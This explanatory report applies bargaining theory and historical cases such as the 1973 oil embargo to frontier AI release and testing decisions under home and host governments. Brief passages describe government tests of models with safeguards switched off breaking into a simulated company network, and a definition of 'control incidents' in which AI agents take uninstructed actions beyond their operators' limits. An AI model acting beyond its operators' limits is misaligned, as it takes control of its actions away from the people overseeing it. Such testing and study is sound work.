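# How corporate and national interests shape release and safety decisions at frontier AI developers

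## Corporate interest, national interest and the decisions they affect

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Examples include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China. These companies seek customers worldwide, but each is subject above all to one country's law. For example, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government barred every foreign national from using two of the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

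A company's home country is the one whose law and government have the most power over it, usually because its headquarters and main assets are there. Any other country where the company sells, employs people or keeps data centres is a host country. India is a host country for Anthropic, whose Indian partner Tata Consultancy Services plans to provide Claude models to 50,000 of its own employees across 56 countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) similarly distinguishes "producer states", in practice the United States and China, from "dependent states", which are all other countries, dependent to varying degrees. The paper notes that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power that developers use to build and run frontier systems. Most governments can therefore deal with frontier developers only as hosts.

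### Two interests, neither of them single

Corporate interest means whatever serves a company's revenue, valuation, independence and stated mission. These goals can conflict within a single decision. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to break the model's safeguards, and it concedes that the policy puts it at a real disadvantage with customers. By its own account, the company gave up some commercial advantage for safety, though outsiders cannot check how much.

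A company's founders, investors and staff also want different things. A founder may care about a public cause or about staying in control. Investors want a return on large sums, such as the $65 billion Anthropic raised in a single funding round in May 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the leading developers commercially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings and they depend on the market's continued confidence. They add that private AI firms owe legal duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government. A company in that position will find a long release delay hard to bear. Among staff, an Anthropic engineer resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI development, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The June order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, who had a personal stake in a dispute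 between their employer and a government they could not vote for.

National interest means whatever serves a country's security, prosperity and autonomy. Political scientists disagree about how to establish what that is, and a government's wishes are only one piece of evidence. American policy on model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy) shows why the two should be distinguished. In January 2025, in its final days, the Biden administration placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and sorted other countries into three tiers of access. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect. This reflected a change of government, since the country's interest can hardly have reversed in four months.

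Different parts of a single government can also have different priorities. A security agency tends to focus on what an adversary could do with a model, while a commerce ministry tends to focus on how many foreign customers will buy it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, told the Associated Press that the Trump administration was framing model safety as a national security matter, and that this overshadowed risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The public may also disagree with the government. President Trump supports the rapid expansion of data centres, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports, while communities across the country oppose them over electricity demand and utility costs. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a US survey in which opposition to local data centres rose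 by 12 points in four months.

### Public bodies and export controls

Four public bodies matter most to the decisions of frontier developers:

- The US Commerce Department is the federal ministry for trade and industry. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, and the department sent Anthropic the June letter, as a US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).
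- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, and by October 2026 it had a new official name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It dates from November 2023 and has no legal power to make companies share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out.
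- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, including American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU.

CAISI combines aims that other countries might keep apart. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the secure deployment of American AI among the centre's focus areas, along with shaping the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Foreign readers of CAISI's assessments have to consider both roles. Control of the centre is also disputed within the government. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*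 relays an October 2026 report that the White House planned to bring over three senior CAISI officials because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The centre is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, according to the Associated Press.

An export control requires a company to get government permission, usually a licence, before certain goods, software or know-how go to a foreign country or person. It can apply even when nothing crosses a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) define a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If an engineer from Brazil on a work visa reads controlled source code at her desk in San Francisco, US law treats that as an export to Brazil,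 and her employer needs a licence whenever sending the same code there would require one. A conversation about the technology can also count as an export. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt. Export controls therefore also affect which employees can see controlled technology at an AI developer that recruits worldwide.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe how US export controls reached AI in stages. The controls applied first to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, from October 2022, then to model weights under the short-lived rule, and then to the use of a running model under the June 2026 order. Legal commentators they cite regarded the last step as new because using American software from abroad had not generally counted as an export.

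### Releasing, testing and cooperating

A developer that has finished a model can release it in several ways. A general release opens the model to anyone who signs up. A staged release gives selected users access first and others later, and a regional release limits access to users in certain countries. An open-weight release lets anyone download the trained parameters. The developer can also withhold the model altogether; CAISI has evaluated state-of-the-art models that their developers had not released.

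These decisions overlap in practice. Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 was both staged and regional. The company described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to admit more partners at home and abroad (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on general sale in November, but with stricter safeguards on high-risk cybersecurity help and an additional security review for users who want wider access.

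Open-weight release is the only one of these decisions that the developer cannot undo. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the full weights for release by 27 July. Once people have downloaded the weights, neither the company nor its government can retrieve the copies. A government that wants to influence such a release has to act beforehand, whereas the US government could still intervene after Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people.

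Pre-release testing evaluates a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before the public can use it. The testers may be the company's own staff, a private evaluator such as the British firm Apollo Research, or a government institute. They vary in how independent they are of the developer. The Associated Press notes that the large developers can limit private evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. Government institutes have more standing, but UK AISI and CAISI both need the developer's consent to test a model. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, its internal teams, several private organisations, UK AISI and the US government together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards.

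In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers give the centre access to models before public release and frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that evaluators can measure what the models can do with fewer or no restrictions. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified environments. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since 2024, which continue in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

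A British test from late 2026, which OpenAI agreed to, shows how such access can help a government learn about the exposure of its own country's networks. UK AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with realistic defences and no planted route for an attacker, and told OpenAI's models to take administrative control of its research section. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Conditions favoured the attacker because UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders watched the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not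 prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but still told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* adds that UK AISI had worked with a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the prime minister saw the findings before publication.

Developers cooperate with governments through contracts, information sharing and incident reports. A contract gives the government some leverage over the company as a customer, but may also leave it dependent on the company's product. Through information sharing under the CAISI agreements, the government learns what new models can do and developers get findings that they may use to improve their products. For incidents, NIST and two American security agencies published ten voluntary practices in October 2026, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*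 summarises. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. Actions that an outsider tricked the agent into taking do not count as uninstructed. Because the practices are voluntary, each developer still has a good deal of choice about what to report and to whom.

### Four cases of agreement and conflict

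Any given safety measure may suit the company, its home government, both or neither.

| Who favours the measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Company and home government | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to let CAISI test models before release (NIST) |
| Neither | A constructed case: a host country's safety rule would cost an American developer sales, and CAISI opposes it as burdensome |
| Company only | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower development of new models, and Trump dismisses the concerns (Hindustan Times) |
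| Home government only | The US government bars foreign nationals from Fable 5, and Anthropic complies but disagrees |

The classification applies only to one measure at one time. In its statement objecting to the June order, Anthropic also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that it does so through a transparent and fair statutory process. Trump had dismissed the warnings about AI but soon afterwards announced a voluntary accord in which the companies accepted independent auditors. Motive is easier to infer from cases of disagreement than from cases of agreement, because if both sides wanted a test, the fact that it took place cannot show whose interest was decisive. A host government may also disagree with both.

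A decision of this kind is easier to judge in a fixed order. The first step is to learn what theory and the record of earlier multinational firms would lead one to expect, so that ordinary bargaining does not look sinister. The second is to list the company's ties to each country: its owners, staff, computing power, contracts and legal duties. The third is to examine the decision itself, with its dates and the options the company had. Motives come last because documents seldom settle them. For example, in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Stan reports that a senior official explained the request to Politico: "Because they're American companies." UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, and by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, the institute's access resumed after 17 days. These facts are on record. Anthropic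 probably held the model back because of the White House's policy, but this is an inference, and the company declined to comment.

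## Theories of how multinational firms and governments bargain

The term "multinational corporation" dates from 1960, when the American public administrator David Lilienthal used it for companies based in one country that also operate under the laws of others. Kobrin (2009) points out in *Sovereignty@Bay* that the definition concerned legal jurisdiction from the start. Scholars have disagreed ever since about who has more bargaining power when a company answers to several governments. Most of them wrote about oil, copper and cars, so their theories need some adjustment for companies whose main asset is a file of model weights.

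### Vernon and the obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon of Harvard University published *Sovereignty at Bay* in 1971, after a Harvard project had studied 187 of the largest American multinationals. He argued that firms and states are both legitimate institutions that clash because their scope differs. A firm pursues profit worldwide for its shareholders, whereas a state pursues many goals within its borders for its citizens. The book opens with the line "Suddenly, it seems, the sovereign states are feeling naked," and many readers concluded that multinationals were bringing the nation state to an end. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) recounts Vernon's later complaint that practically everyone remembered the title and hardly anyone remembered the contents.

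The clash is sharpest in the foreign subsidiary. Local law creates the subsidiary, and the local government expects it to serve local interests, but the subsidiary also takes instructions from a headquarters abroad. *Research on transnational corporations*, a later review article by Vernon, describes such units as "serving several masters at once". Vernon added that neither side likes to discuss the problem, because governments would have to give up some authority to solve it and companies fear that divided obligations will look like disloyalty. The absence of a public dispute between a developer and a government is therefore weak evidence that they agreed.

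*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out Vernon's best-known mechanism, the obsolescing bargain, in stages. Before it invests, a company can go elsewhere or has skills that the host country lacks, so the host offers good terms. Once built, a mine or refinery cannot be moved, and the government can treat it as a hostage. The host may also come to value the investment less, particularly if profits are unexpectedly large and the company sends them home. Local competitors may learn the technology. The government then raises taxes, adds conditions or, at the extreme, takes the assets. Both sides may still be better off than without the investment, but the host gets a larger share of the gains than before.

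This theory fitted the nationalisations of the early 1970s, when governments of developing countries took over many foreign mines and oil fields. It fitted other industries less well. Eden and colleagues report that Kobrin tested it in 1987 and found no such shift against manufacturers, particularly in high technology. Manufacturers tended to have smaller and more mobile investments, their know-how was harder to copy, and they could keep the host country interested by supplying new technology. A study of foreign carmakers in Mexico found the reverse pattern. The Mexican government was strongest when the companies wanted to enter its market, and it lost bargaining power once local suppliers and dealers depended on the companies.

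Evidence from India also fits poorly with the simple version of the theory. Between 1973 and 1985, foreign companies with larger investments there were better at protecting their bargains over the long run, although a larger investment should have given the government more leverage over them. Political allies can also affect the outcome. When Chile nationalised two American copper companies, the one with domestic and foreign allies obtained nearly full compensation and the other got nothing. Eden and colleagues propose a broader model in which firms and governments bargain repeatedly over many policies, and the outcome depends on each side's goals, resources and constraints. This model is more realistic, but its many variables make it harder to disprove.

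### Gilpin and Krasner on the home state

Robert Gilpin, an American political scientist, doubted that multinationals had become independent of their home governments. He defined political economy as the interaction of "the pursuit of wealth and the pursuit of power" (quoted in Cohen, *Robert Gilpin and the Early Development of International Political Economy*). In an essay drawing on the history of the British Empire and on American relations with Europe and Japan, he argued that multinationals reflect their home governments' policies. He developed the case in *U.S. Power and the Multinational Corporation* (1975).

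In Gilpin's account, a multinational company can depend on its home state's political protection while gradually eroding that state's power. Gilpin (1987), in *The Political Economy of International Relations*, recalled concluding that America's security ties with Western Europe had greatly helped American companies expand there, and that American power had provided the political framework for their business. According to Kirkus Reviews (1975), Gilpin warned in his 1975 book that investment abroad brought short-run profits but weakened the investing country, because wealth and then power moved outward, as he thought had happened to nineteenth-century Britain.

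Stephen Krasner, another American political scientist, asked whether the US government had aims of its own or merely acted for its companies. In *Defending the National Interest* (1978) he studied American policy on foreign investments in raw materials. He defined the national interest as a consistent set of objectives pursued by central decision makers, chiefly the White House and the State Department. He found that these officials cared most about broad foreign policy goals, then about secure supplies, and least about competition and lower prices.

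Krasner learned most from cases in which the companies and the government wanted different things. The outcome in these cases depended heavily on who had to act. Companies could often frustrate the government when it needed them to do something. In the 1920s, for example, most American rubber firms ignored the government's call to invest outside British territories. Companies were much less successful when they needed the government to act, and even the largest could not get it to use force on their behalf against its own judgement.

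Vernon objected that Gilpin and Krasner assumed that states have clear goals and expected companies to follow them. He thought the economic policies of democracies result from a constant struggle among domestic interests. The reported friction between the White House and the Commerce Department over CAISI is a recent example. Krasner's definition of the national interest as whatever central decision makers consistently pursue is also weak, because it implies that they can never be consistently wrong about it. Yet Krasner himself thought that their anti-communism had damaged American society, above all through the Vietnam War.

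These objections count less against Gilpin's point about dependence than against his view that companies reflect their governments' policies. Kobrin largely defends Vernon, but he notes that a multinational corporation is, in law, only a set of national companies with a common parent. Most of those parents had a clear home country whose government could influence them.

### Reich and Tyson on which firms are national

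Gilpin and Krasner could largely take a company's nationality for granted. Robert Reich, then at Harvard, questioned that assumption in "Who Is Us?" (1990). He compared an American-owned company that employs mostly foreigners with a foreign-owned company that does much of its research and manufacturing in the United States, and thought the second contributed more to American prosperity. Because money and ownership move easily across borders while most workers stay, he wanted the government to invest in workers' skills and welcome any company that brought good jobs.

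The economist Laura Tyson replied in "They Are Not Us" (1991) that American multinationals still kept most of their assets, jobs and research at home, so their success remained closely connected to the country's. She also thought it risky to depend on a few foreign-owned suppliers in important industries, because their owners or governments might put other countries' interests ahead of America's.

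Reich and Tyson disagreed partly about a factual question, how much work companies kept at home. The rest of their disagreement arose because they emphasized different national interests. Reich was concerned mainly with prosperity, while Tyson was also concerned with control. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London and an American parent. Its research jobs are a British strength by Reich's criterion, but the lab is American by Tyson's because the parent company in California makes the final decisions.

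Tyson's criterion is more useful in a dispute over whether to release a model. Kobrin notes that the US government has long held that ownership and control determine a subsidiary's nationality. He expected this rule to become harder to apply as companies formed looser alliances with no obvious centre. That may yet happen in AI, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department had no difficulty identifying which company to write to. Reich's criterion matters more over a longer period, because skilled people can choose another country. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017.

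### Farrell and Newman on network hubs

In "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that global networks tend to grow unevenly, so that most traffic passes through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub, and with agencies able to use that authority, can monitor what passes through or cut others off. They call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. Their examples included SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. Their argument challenged the view, once common among economists and political scientists, that trade and shared infrastructure would restrain governments because a rupture would hurt everyone.

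In Vernon's obsolescing bargain, a host country gains leverage over a company because the company's property is in its territory. Farrell and Newman instead describe a government that gains leverage over other countries because those countries depend on a company it has power over. The company may not want to take part.

Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI, where the hub is a few products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. They regard the June 2026 order as the closing of a chokepoint. The panopticon effect is also possible in principle. For instance, a government might want the Fable 5 customer data that Anthropic retains, although Anthropic's retention of the data is not evidence that any government has obtained it.

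Coercion also encourages other countries to find alternatives, which limits how often a government can use it. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own navigation systems. Woodward and Rogoyski expect something similar in AI. They note that after the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

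Losing access to a foreign company's AI models does less harm to a country that has a good substitute. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network that took 32 steps to complete. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, whose safeguards the testers had switched off. For this type of work, a country that lost access to the American models would have had a usable but clearly weaker alternative.

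### Bremmer on technology firms as powers

All of these theories treat states as the main holders of power. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in "The Technopolar Moment" (2021) that the largest technology firms are powers in their own right, because they write and enforce the rules of the digital spaces where people work and talk, and governments rely on them for essential services. He also distinguished firms that seek worldwide markets from those that align with their home government and those whose founders hope that technology will outgrow the state.

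Australia's 2021 dispute with two American platforms gives this claim some support. When the government proposed to make them pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*). The parties eventually reached an agreement, so the companies had considerable bargaining power but were not free to ignore the government. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also calculate that Alphabet's annual revenue of $183 billion would rank 54th among national economies. This overstates the company's relative size, because revenue includes money passed on to suppliers, whereas GDP counts only the value a country adds.

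Stephen Walt, a Harvard scholar of international relations, replied to Bremmer in 2021 that states still have the decisive advantages, including armed force and the loyalty of their citizens. Anthropic complied with the June 2026 order despite its objections, which supports Walt's argument as it applies to home governments. Bremmer's claim is more plausible for small host countries, which may need a developer's product more than the developer needs their business.

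### A rule for incompatible demands

A simple rule, adapted from the economics of law enforcement, brings much of this together. Suppose that a home government and a host government make demands that a company cannot both meet. The company will tend to obey the home government if

p(home) × L(home) > p(host) × L(host)

and the host government if the inequality runs the other way. Here p is the probability, as the company estimates it, that a government will actually enforce its demand if the company disobeys. L is what the company would then lose through fines, lost sales, seized assets or withdrawn licences. Suppose, with invented figures, that the host has a 20 per cent chance of imposing a loss of $1 billion and the home government a 10 per cent chance of imposing one of $5 billion. The expected losses are $200 million and $500 million, so the company obeys its home government although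 that government is less likely to act.

The theories can help estimate these quantities. On Vernon's account, L(host) grows with the property a company has in the host country. Gilpin's argument implies that L(home) is usually large, because it includes the protection the company enjoys abroad. Krasner's cases suggest that p(home) is lower when the home government is divided or needs the company's help, because such a government is less likely to carry out a threat. Bremmer's argument implies that a company may reduce p for any government that depends on its services.

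The rule applies only if the demands really are incompatible. A developer can often satisfy two governments by offering different versions of a model in different countries. It also leaves out several things that can change a decision:

- Conviction: a founder may refuse an order on principle and accept the loss.
- Reputation: obeying one government may make customers in other countries doubt the company's future promises.
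- Staff: researchers may resign over a decision, and a developer cannot easily replace them.
- Litigation: a company can challenge an order in court, sometimes while complying with it, and a judge may suspend the penalty.
- Leaving: a company can abandon a host country. This limits what the host can impose, because the company will not pay more to stay than staying is worth. Leaving the home country is much harder.

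One could count most of these as part of L, but an analyst who adds a large reputational loss after learning what the company did can make the rule appear to fit any decision. The estimates of p and L should therefore come from evidence that predates the decision. Attitudes to risk cause another difficulty. Vernon attributed much of the spread of multinationals to cautious managers who were trying to reduce threats with imperfect information. Such managers may obey whichever government could ruin the company, even if defying another government would carry a larger expected loss.

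### Predictions for AI developers

A host government's leverage depends on how the developer makes its model available.

| How users get the model | What a host government can seize or stop | Who can withdraw the model later |
|---|---|---|
| From data centres in the home country | Local sales, offices and staff, but no copy of the model | The developer, on its own decision or its home government's order |
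| From a data centre in the host country | Local sales, offices and staff, plus buildings, chips and possibly stored weights | The developer, on its own decision or either government's order |
| By downloading open weights | Local use and services, but not the copies already in circulation | Nobody |

If a developer serves its model from its home country, a host government's main leverage is access to its domestic market. That leverage should grow with the developer's sales in the country and depend little on how long the developer has operated there. This prediction would be wrong if small host countries won concessions as often as large ones. The EU, which bargains for 27 national markets, should win more concessions than its members could separately. The developer also gains leverage, much as the carmakers did in Mexico, once local businesses have built the model into their work.

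A data centre abroad is closer to the mine in Vernon's theory, which predicts that the host government will offer cheap land, electricity or tax relief before construction and ask the developer for more afterwards. The effect is likely to be weaker than it was in mining because chips age quickly and the host will want newer ones and better models. Another company often owns the building, so the developer would bear only part of the loss. A host that seized the machines might also be unable to use the model weights if the developer had encrypted them. The developer's home government also has an interest in such a project because weights stored abroad are harder for it to protect. Comparing the taxes and conditions that a host sets before construction with those it sets some years later would test the prediction.

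Once a developer has published a model's weights, governments can only put pressure on its staff, its other business or its next model, or restrict the hardware people need to run the current one. The US government's attempt to control strong encryption in the 1990s is a partial precedent. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the government classed encryption as a munition, but the knowledge spread through academic publications and open-source software, and by 2000 the controls had largely been dismantled. But encryption runs on an ordinary computer, while a model as large as Kimi K3 needs expensive equipment, so chip controls could still limit who runs such a model at scale.

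When home and host governments make incompatible demands, the expected-loss rule predicts that developers will usually obey the home government, in China as in the United States. It predicts exceptions mainly where the host market is large and the home government's threat is weak. If a developer released a model abroad in defiance of a credible order from its home government, that would be strong evidence against the rule. Krasner's findings also suggest that a home government will find it easier to make a developer withhold a model than to make it build something it does not want to build.

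Multinationals supported treaties against double taxation because they feared that tax collectors in different countries would act without coordination. Vernon also suggested that companies would support other international agreements for the same reason, though he admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question. If he was right, developers that face separate testing demands from Washington, London and Brussels should press those governments to accept one another's results. Developers that preferred to negotiate with each government separately would probably expect better terms that way.

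## What multinational firms did when governments disagreed

Earlier multinationals offer a partial test of the prediction that companies usually obey their home government. In 1973 American oil companies enforced a foreign embargo against the United States. In 1982 the French subsidiary of a Texan company shipped equipment to the Soviet Union after the US government forbade it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most Western companies with Russian subsidiaries kept them despite pressure to leave. Host countries had more influence in these cases than Gilpin's work suggests, mainly because the property and people that mattered were on their territory.

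### Aramco and the oil embargo of 1973

Aramco, the Arabian American Oil Company, pumped Saudi oil under a concession, a contract giving it exclusive rights to the oil in a large area. Exxon, Mobil, Texaco and Standard Oil of California owned most of it. The company had long relied on Washington without accepting its control. The Senate Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations (1975), in *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, recounts that in 1943 its owners persuaded President Roosevelt to send wartime aid to the Saudi king. When his government tried to buy the whole concession, and later a third of it, the owners refused.

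In May 1973, before the embargo, King Faisal threatened to nationalise Aramco's operations unless the United States changed its policy towards Israel, according to JTA's *Testimony Shows Aramco Officials Carried out Faisal's Order* (1974). Aramco's four owners then lobbied on his behalf for about six months and reported to him on their efforts. The chairman of Standard Oil of California wrote to shareholders and employees in support of Arab aspirations, and in October the companies warned President Nixon against giving Israel more military aid. American policy became friendlier to the Arab states, but the chief counsel of a Senate inquiry said it had found no evidence that the lobbying caused the change.

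War broke out in the Middle East that October, and the United States flew weapons to Israel. The Arab oil ministers cut exports on 17 October, and within days their governments stopped shipments to the United States and several other countries, according to the Center for Israel Education. Aramco received its formal instructions on 21 October and helped enforce the embargo. Its chief executive, Frank Jungers, recalled in memoirs quoted by MarineLink that the company had to certify that every barrel reached its approved destination and set up a special group to do so.

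American imports of Arab oil fell from 1.2 million barrels a day to 18,000 by February 1974, which cut the country's total oil supply by 7.4 per cent, according to *The Reckoning*, a chapter of Sampson's history of the seven largest oil companies. The companies could have replaced more of the lost oil from elsewhere, but they were afraid to favour the United States over their other customers. American imports from Iran rose only from 200,000 to 400,000 barrels a day, and the United States lost a somewhat larger share of its supply than other countries did.

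The companies treated the Netherlands, which was also under embargo, in much the same way. Shell, a British-Dutch company, trebled Dutch deliveries from Nigeria and doubled those from Iran, so that the Dutch shortage was no worse than the average. Robert Stobaugh of Harvard, who analysed the results for the Senate, concluded that the companies had obeyed the terms of the embargo there but frustrated its purpose. In Britain, the prime minister, Edward Heath, demanded full supplies from BP, reminding its chairman that the government owned half the company. The chairman replied that he would obey only if Heath told him in writing which other countries should go short, and Heath backed down.

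Washington seems never to have ordered Aramco to break the embargo, so it would be wrong to conclude that the company's owners defied their own government. Sampson reports that some of the companies had asked governments to decide how to share out the oil, and that the governments could not agree and did not want the responsibility. Saudi Arabia, however, could take away Aramco's concession. In the terms of the expected-loss rule, the owners faced a small likely penalty at home and an enormous one abroad. American officials did take the matter seriously. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office records that the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, proposed seizing oil fields in the Gulf, but this would have used force against the producing countries, not the companies.

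Akins (1974) reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in Saudi Arabia to the Department of State* that the Saudis had secretly decided to resume supplies to two American fleets, provided that no books in the kingdom showed the deliveries. After Jungers told oil ministry officials about it, the minister denied having given the order, and the plan collapsed. Aramco had not told the American embassy. MarineLink describes an exception under which Aramco did load supplies for the US Navy, so the accounts either conflict or concern different deliveries. The public could not have known of either at the time.

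### How far AI companies resemble oil companies

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares the sale of "sovereign" AI with the oil concessions of the twentieth century. Companies now offer governments data centres, cloud services and language models under that label, which suggests the buyer will be in control. Companies and governments have presented both oil and AI as necessary for growth and national power. A wartime Esso map showed oil as the key to victory, and a map that Nvidia gave investors in 2024 showed Nvidia's part in national AI projects around the world. Oil companies also gained rights over territory that states normally keep for themselves, and AI companies may gain similar influence over a country's technology while describing the arrangement as independence.

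The resemblance has limits, some of which Yew and colleagues point out. Foreign oil companies came to a country to get a resource, whereas AI companies come to supply one. Oil exists only in certain places, while a country with enough chips and electricity can in principle run AI anywhere. Saudi Arabia could make Aramco obey because Aramco could not move the wells, but a developer that serves a country from abroad has no comparable asset there.

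A developer's home government is therefore in the best position to copy the Saudi embargo. Stobaugh also thought the embargo had been easier to enforce because Saudi Arabia had to deal with only four buyers rather than a hundred. By the same reasoning, Washington can cut off access to frontier models more easily while only a few American companies make them. But a country that has already downloaded a model's weights can keep using them after it is cut off, whereas a country under an oil embargo needs new oil every day.

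### Dresser France and the Soviet pipeline

In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Reagan restricted exports of equipment for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. American companies generally obeyed. General Electric had a $175 million contract to supply turbine parts, and its spokesman told the Multinational Monitor (1982) that the company would "of course comply". Caterpillar, which made pipelaying machines, objected that Soviet buyers would buy from its Japanese rival Komatsu instead.

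In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. *Dresser Industries* (Appleton, 1984) describes the effect on Dresser France, which had licensed compressor technology from its American parent, Dresser Industries of Dallas, in 1976 and was due to supply 21 compressors for the pipeline. The French government ordered Dresser France to deliver them. On 23 August the parent and the subsidiary sued in Washington to prevent American sanctions, according to Judge Green's order. Three days later Dresser France shipped three compressors to Riga.

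About two hours after the ship sailed, the US Commerce Department applied for an order denying Dresser France all American exports, and obtained it the same day. Twelve days later the department narrowed the order to oil and gas equipment. In September and October it imposed similar orders on Italian, Scottish and German companies that had also shipped equipment. The courts refused to suspend the sanctions on Dresser. On 13 November, less than three months after the first shipment, the administration dropped the pipeline controls.

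Both governments had serious arguments. The Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982) supported the ban because it drew attention to the Soviet economy's weakness and the danger of European dependence on Soviet energy. West European governments said the ban had no legal basis, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. In France, opposition politicians argued that President Mitterrand's order might be illegal and would damage relations with the United States, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US readies pipeline penalties* (1982).

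The legal dispute turned on three questions:

- Jurisdiction: Dresser argued that a law on foreign policy controls could not bind a French company acting in France. The American government claimed authority over it because of its American owner and technology.
- Timing: Dresser France had received the technology years before the ban. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that American licences had long required foreign buyers to accept American rules on resale, but Dresser denied that its subsidiary had agreed to rules made later.
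- Compulsion: Dresser said its subsidiary had no choice, because employees who disobeyed the French order faced civil and criminal penalties. The American government answered that the company had not tried to get out of the order and had in fact encouraged France to issue it.

The last accusation matters for judging motive because a company can truthfully say that a government compelled it to act even if it wanted the order. Appleton treats the American charge as a claim made in litigation, not an established fact.

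The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models raised a similar question about how far American law extends. But a host government would find it hard to copy France's response. The compressors were in a French factory, with French workers who could load them on a ship, but an American developer's sales office in Paris may have no model weights to hand over. Dresser's experience suggests that a home government may relax its penalties if they seriously strain relations with allies, although one episode is not enough to tell how often this happens.

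### Leaving Russia after 2022

Single cases cannot show what companies usually do. In *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia*, Evenett and Pisani (2023) identified companies based in the EU and the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, that owned subsidiaries in Russia when the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. They then counted the companies that they could confirm had sold or otherwise given up at least one of those subsidiaries.

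There were 1,404 such companies, with 2,405 Russian subsidiaries. By late November 2022, 120 of the companies, about 8.5 per cent, had divested at least one subsidiary (The Moscow Times, 2023). American firms had made more confirmed exits than firms from the EU or Japan. The study had not yet been peer reviewed. The University of St. Gallen (2023), where Evenett worked, said the rate had barely changed during the last quarter of the year.

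A Yale University team that had tracked large multinationals since the first days of the war gave a very different picture. A year later, it said more than 1,000 companies had curtailed their Russian operations. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Two scientific groups clash over methodology behind exodus of Western companies* describes the dispute between the two teams. Much of the difference in their findings comes from what each team counted.

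| | Evenett and Pisani | Yale |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies | All identified EU and G7 firms with Russian subsidiaries | Major multinationals that the team tracked |
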